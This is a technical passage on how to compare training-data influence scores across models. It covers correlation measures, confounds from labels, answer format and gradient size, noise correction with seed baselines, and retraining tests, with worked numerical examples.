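Käming, Dawid and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised machine learning of topological phase transitions from experimental data*, used influence functions to study a network that identifies phases of matter from images of ultracold atoms. They warn that influence values can be compared only between training examples, for the same test example and the same model. They explain that the size of the scores is proportional to the uncertainty of the prediction. For example, the network was extremely confident about one test image, and nearly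 every training image had practically zero influence on that prediction.

A formula that Koh and Liang give for logistic regression shows why. Let the labels $y$ be +1 or −1, and let $p_i$ and $p_t$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the correct labels of training example $i$ and test example $t$. With positive scores for helpful examples, the influence is

$$s(i,t)=(1-p_t)\,(1-p_i)\,y_iy_t\;x_t^\top H^{-1}x_i.$$

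The factor $1-p_t$ is the same for every training example, so a model that is more confident about the test example gives them all smaller scores. Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients don't depend on scale, so it still makes sense to correlate two models' scores for a single test example, even though it doesn't make sense to compare the raw scores directly.

Pooling the scores of several test examples brings the factor back. Suppose there are ten test examples, and the scores for each average zero. Both models are unsure about one of them, so its scores have a standard deviation of 10 in each model, and they correlate at 0.9. For the other nine the standard deviation is 1 and the correlation is zero. The pooled correlation is

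$$\frac{100\times0.9}{100+9\times1}=0.83,$$

while the average of the ten separate correlations is 0.09. The pooled figure describes one test example and almost ignores the rest.

Differences in average score between test examples can also raise the correlation when scores are pooled. If half the test examples have scores centred on +2 in both models and the other half on −2, with scatter of standard deviation 1 that is unrelated between the models, the pooled correlation is 0.8. Influence functions and gradient dot products do not have this problem at an exact minimum of the average training loss, because the training gradients sum to zero there, and so do the scores for each test example. Gradient cosine divides each training gradient by its own length, so its scores need not sum to zero.

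### Three measures of agreement

Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation and the overlap of the top-ranked examples can give completely different answers when a few scores are very large. Here are invented scores from three models for one test example:

| Training example | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 3 |
| 2 | 80 | 95 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | −4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
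| 5 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 9 | −3 | 3 | −80 |
| 10 | −4 | 4 | −100 |

| Models compared | Pearson | Spearman | Overlap of top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | −0.03 | 100% |
| A and C | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0% |

Two examples are very helpful in both models $A$ and $B$, but the models rank the other eight in opposite orders. Models $A$ and $C$ rank the examples in nearly the same order, but the large scores are for helpful examples in $A$ and harmful ones in $C$.

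Measures of agreement can also differ widely on real influence scores. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged leave-one-out effects over 20 MNIST networks and compared two such averages, the Pearson correlation was 0.595 but the Spearman correlation was only 0.130. This would happen if a few images had large, repeatable effects and the order of the others was mostly noise. Gradient cosine scores on the handwritten letters had a Pearson correlation of 0.963 between seeds, but the top tenths of the lists shared only 35 per cent of their images.

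The best measure depends on how the scores will be used. Pearson's correlation is suitable for predicting the total effect of deleting a set of examples, because the prediction is the sum of their scores and the large ones matter most. For deleting the top 5 per cent of examples, the relevant measure is the overlap between the two models' top 5 per cent. Spearman's correlation suits uses that depend on the whole ranking, but only if the middle of the ranking contains real information.

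Paulo and colleagues ordered the bad advice by influence and trained the language model OLMo separately on each tenth. Training on the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. In between, the rate mostly rose with influence. Spearman's correlation is therefore a reasonable choice for those data.

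An overlap also has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If $o$ is the observed overlap and $c$ the chance level, $(o-c)/(1-c)$ is 0 when the overlap is at chance and 1 when the lists are identical. For the letters, $o=0.35$ and $c=0.1$, which gives 0.28. Shared labels alone could produce an overlap of 20 per cent, and if $c$ is set to 0.2 for this reason, the result falls to 0.19.

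### Agreement from labels and answer formats

Shared labels can make two models' scores agree, as with the small image networks of 2021. In the logistic-regression formula, the labels enter through the product $y_iy_t$. To remove this effect, an analyst can correlate the scores among training examples with the same label, then average the correlations over labels. This within-label correlation measures agreement about individual examples, so the original correlation is still worth reporting as a measure of agreement about which classes of example help.

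Much of the text used to train language models has no class labels, but the format of an answer can serve as a label. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated format from subject matter by rewriting the questions in five question-answering benchmarks, including trivia, school mathematics and code, for seven answer formats. The formats fell into three classes: yes-or-no judgements, choices among four options, and answers in JSON, a structured data format. They then compared the loss gradients of 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets.

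After correction for noise, gradients from different benchmarks with the same answer format had a cosine of about 0.4, while gradients from the same benchmark in formats from different classes had a cosine of about zero. For example, trivia questions with lettered answers had gradients similar to those of mathematics questions with lettered answers, but not to those of the trivia benchmark with JSON answers. This pattern held across eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and was already present early in pretraining.

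These cosines compare datasets within one model, not influence scores between models. But if format dominates the gradients in every model, any two models' scores will tend to be high for examples in the test question's format, whatever else the models have learned. Kim and colleagues also examined the data that LESS, the gradient-based selection method, chose for three targets. The selection for multiple-choice exam questions contained 3.7 times the usual share of examples with lettered answers. When a dataset mixes formats, it is therefore safer to correlate scores within each format as well as over the whole list.

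This adjustment can remove real agreement too. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, training on data in the right format often does improve benchmark scores.

### Agreement from gradient size

Training examples with large losses in both models can also make the models' scores agree, because the factor $1-p_i$ in the formula is large for them. Scores of similar magnitude raise Pearson's correlation only if their signs also match, but they can increase the overlap between lists ranked by absolute score even when the signs differ.

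*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) identified the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With ordinary influence functions, only 4,869 different images filled these 50,000 places, and the network gave them an average probability of 0.51. If the same few thousand training images are difficult for two models, their lists could overlap for most test images even if the models share nothing specific to any of those test images.

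To correct this, they divide each score by the training example's overall effect on the model. One version divides by $\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$, the size of the parameter change the example causes, where $g_i$ is its loss gradient. The ranking then depends on the cosine between the parameter change and the test gradient. The other version divides by $\sqrt{s(i,i)}$, the square root of the example's influence on itself. After normalisation, about 26,430 different images filled the same 50,000 places, with an average probability of 0.93.

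A method that takes less computation is to scale every gradient to length 1 before computing influence, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) tested scaling on an MNIST network whose training data included wrong labels. With scaling, the three most helpful training images for a test image of a 5 were 5s in a similar style. Without scaling, an image wrongly labelled as a 5 could rank among the most helpful because its gradient was large.

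But gradient size is also part of an example's real effect. When Koh and Liang left out the training-loss factor, many examples that should have had almost no influence got high scores. Normalised scores leave out gradient size, so a comparison should include both normalised and unnormalised scores.

An analyst can estimate how much of the agreement is general, rather than specific to the test example, by correlating model $A$'s scores for one test example with model $B$'s scores for a different test example of the same class. Suppose the correlation is 0.60 for matching test examples and 0.45 for mismatched ones. If the general part is the same in both models, it accounts for 45% of the variance in the scores, and the part specific to each test example accounts for the other 55%. The correlation between the specific parts is then only $(0.60-0.45)/0.55=0.27$.

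The seed baseline needs the same controls for labels and gradient size, because both also raise the correlation between two seeds. Comparing a within-label correlation between models with a baseline computed over all labels would exaggerate the difference between the models.

### Correcting for noise

Random noise pulls a correlation towards zero, and the seed baseline gives a way to estimate by how much. Suppose each model's score for a training example is the sum of a stable part and noise:

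$$s_A=T_A+e_A,\qquad s_B=T_B+e_B.$$

The noise averages zero and is independent of the stable parts and of the other model's noise. It then contributes nothing to the covariance between the models, which is just $\operatorname{Cov}(T_A,T_B)$. It does increase the variance of each list. A list's reliability is the share of its variance that is stable, $r_A=\operatorname{Var}(T_A)/\operatorname{Var}(s_A)$, and likewise for $B$. Hence

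$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T_A,T_B)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(s_A)\operatorname{Var}(s_B)}}=\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_Ar_B}.$$

Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{r_Ar_B}$ recovers the correlation between the stable parts. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) traces this result to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904.

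A second run of model $A$ has the same stable part and new noise. The covariance between the two runs is $\operatorname{Var}(T_A)$, so their correlation is exactly $r_A$, and the seed baseline can serve as the reliability. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* uses the same design for two quantities in yeast. It estimates each quantity's reliability from two repeated measurements, and combines all four correlations between a measurement of one and a measurement of the other. An analyst with two seeds per model can also use all four pairs, but a simple average is safer than the paper's geometric mean because influence correlations can be negative.

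For the language models trained on harmful advice, the baseline was 0.75 to 0.85. If both models have a reliability of 0.8, the square root of the product is also 0.8, so an observed correlation of 0.3 becomes about 0.38 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.75. The exact baseline changes these figures only a little:

| Observed correlation | Baseline 0.75 | Baseline 0.80 | Baseline 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
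| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The corrected values are all well below 1, so noise between seeds explains only a small part of the disagreement. These values are approximate because the correction is derived for Pearson's correlation but applied here to Spearman's.

Kim and colleagues applied the same correction to gradients. They divided the average cosine between two datasets by the square root of the product of the average cosines within each dataset. For example, a raw cosine of 0.02 would become 0.4 if both within-dataset averages were 0.05.

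### When the correction misleads

Dividing by the seed baseline treats all variation between seeds as noise, but models trained with different seeds can really depend on different examples. The corrected figure of 0.38 therefore estimates the correlation between two training procedures' scores after each procedure's scores are averaged over many seeds. It does not apply to two particular trained models, because their seed-specific differences are part of what the analyst wants to know.

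For two particular models, the reliability of each model's scores should be estimated by repeating the measurement on that same model. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compressed the gradients with a random matrix, so a repeat could use new answers and a new matrix. If the repeated scores correlated at 0.95 in both models, correcting for unreliability would raise a correlation of 0.3 between the models only to 0.32.

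Errors that both models share are harder to detect. Saccenti and colleagues show that shared error can inflate a correlation or even reverse its sign. If its variance is $\gamma^2$ times that of the true signal in both lists and there is no other noise, the observed correlation is

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}+\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

An attribution method that overrated the same examples in every model would raise the correlation between the models' scores. With $\gamma^2=0.5$, a true correlation of −0.2 would appear as +0.2. If the method's error also repeated from seed to seed, the baseline would be 1 and the correction would change nothing. A high baseline therefore shows that the scores are consistent across seeds, but they can still be wrong.

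Low baselines cause a different problem, because dividing by a small, uncertain number makes the result unstable. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated realistic psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about a tenth of them exceeded 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The influence functions of 2021 had a seed baseline as low as 0.008 on MNIST. With that baseline, an observed correlation of 0.004 would be corrected to 0.5, and one of 0.012 to 1.5. With 1,000 training images, the correlation between two unrelated lists often differs from zero by 0.03, so chance alone could produce either observed value.

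Scoring more training examples does not reduce the bias towards zero. Rouder and colleagues point out that testing more people makes an estimate more precise, but only more trials per person reduce the bias. Here, training examples correspond to people and repeated runs correspond to trials. Scores for a million examples from one seed can therefore give a very precise estimate of a correlation that noise has made far too low. Averaging scores over seeds reduces the bias because it makes the scores more reliable. By the formula for averaged runs in the earlier discussion of expected influence, four seeds would raise a reliability of 0.8 to 0.94.

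### Four common results and the tests that would decide

Whether a correlation is low or high depends on the baseline. A correlation of 0.5 is low if both models have a baseline of 0.9, but near the maximum if both have a baseline of 0.55.

| Result | What one may conclude | Deciding retraining test |
|---|---|---|
| Low correlation, low seed baseline | Nothing yet about differences between the models, because the scores do not repeat even within one of them. | Retrain each model with many seeds, with and without the same groups of examples. If the average effects repeat but the scores do not predict them, the estimator is at fault. If single runs vary much more than the average effect, noise is hiding it. |
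| Low correlation, high seed baseline | The scores differ consistently between the models. The cause may be a real difference in dependence or a repeatable error in the scores. | Remove each model's top-ranked group in turn and retrain both models. If each model suffers most from losing its own group, the difference is real. |
| High correlation for groups, low for single examples | The models respond to similar kinds of data. Their rankings within each kind differ or are too noisy to compare. | Within one group, remove the half that model $A$ ranks higher, then separately the half that model $B$ ranks higher. If both removals have the same effect on both models, the examples are probably interchangeable. |
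| High correlation for gradient similarity, low for influence functions | The result depends on the method. Labels or gradient size may explain the high figure, and directions that the inverse Hessian amplifies may explain the low one. | Retrain both models on the same random subsets, with several seeds each. Correlate the measured effects between the models, and check which method predicts them better in each model. |

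The 2021 image networks belong in the first row and the 2026 language models in the second. Filtering one language model's data with another's scores indicated that at least part of the models' disagreement was real.

In the third case, random groups of the same size provide a comparison. If examples act independently, summing scores within random groups does not change the expected correlation.

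In the last case, the analyst should vary the damping constant before retraining. If the correlation rises steadily with damping, the disagreement lies mainly in low-curvature directions. Retraining can then show whether those directions matter.

### What a low correlation leaves open

Two models' influence scores can have a low correlation even if each list is accurate for its own model, because the models may depend on the training examples differently. Both lists could also be wrong. The correlation does limit how accurately both lists can estimate the same effects. If the lists have a correlation of $\rho$, no single set of true effects can have a correlation above $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with both. For $\rho=0.3$ this limit is 0.81, so two fairly accurate estimates of the same effects could disagree this much if their errors pointed in opposite directions. If the errors were independent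 and the lists equally accurate, each list would have a correlation of only 0.55 with the true effects.

A low correlation between influence scores also doesn't show that the models represent their inputs differently. In the theory section's worked example, the undamped influence correlation was 0.10, but the models' representations had a CKA of 0.93. Only a direct comparison of the activations can show whether the representations differ, and it should use a measure that also counts low-variance directions.

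The models may also predict equally well. Käming and colleagues trained one network on their original images and another on versions with the effect of a physically irrelevant property, the atoms' position in a cycle of motion, removed. The most influential training examples resembled the test image in this property only for the first network, but the two networks had similar accuracy. They are not a strict example of the Rashomon effect because they were trained on different versions of the images. When two models are meant to be a strict example, the analyst should compare their predicted probabilities, not just their predicted classes, on both the training and the test examples.
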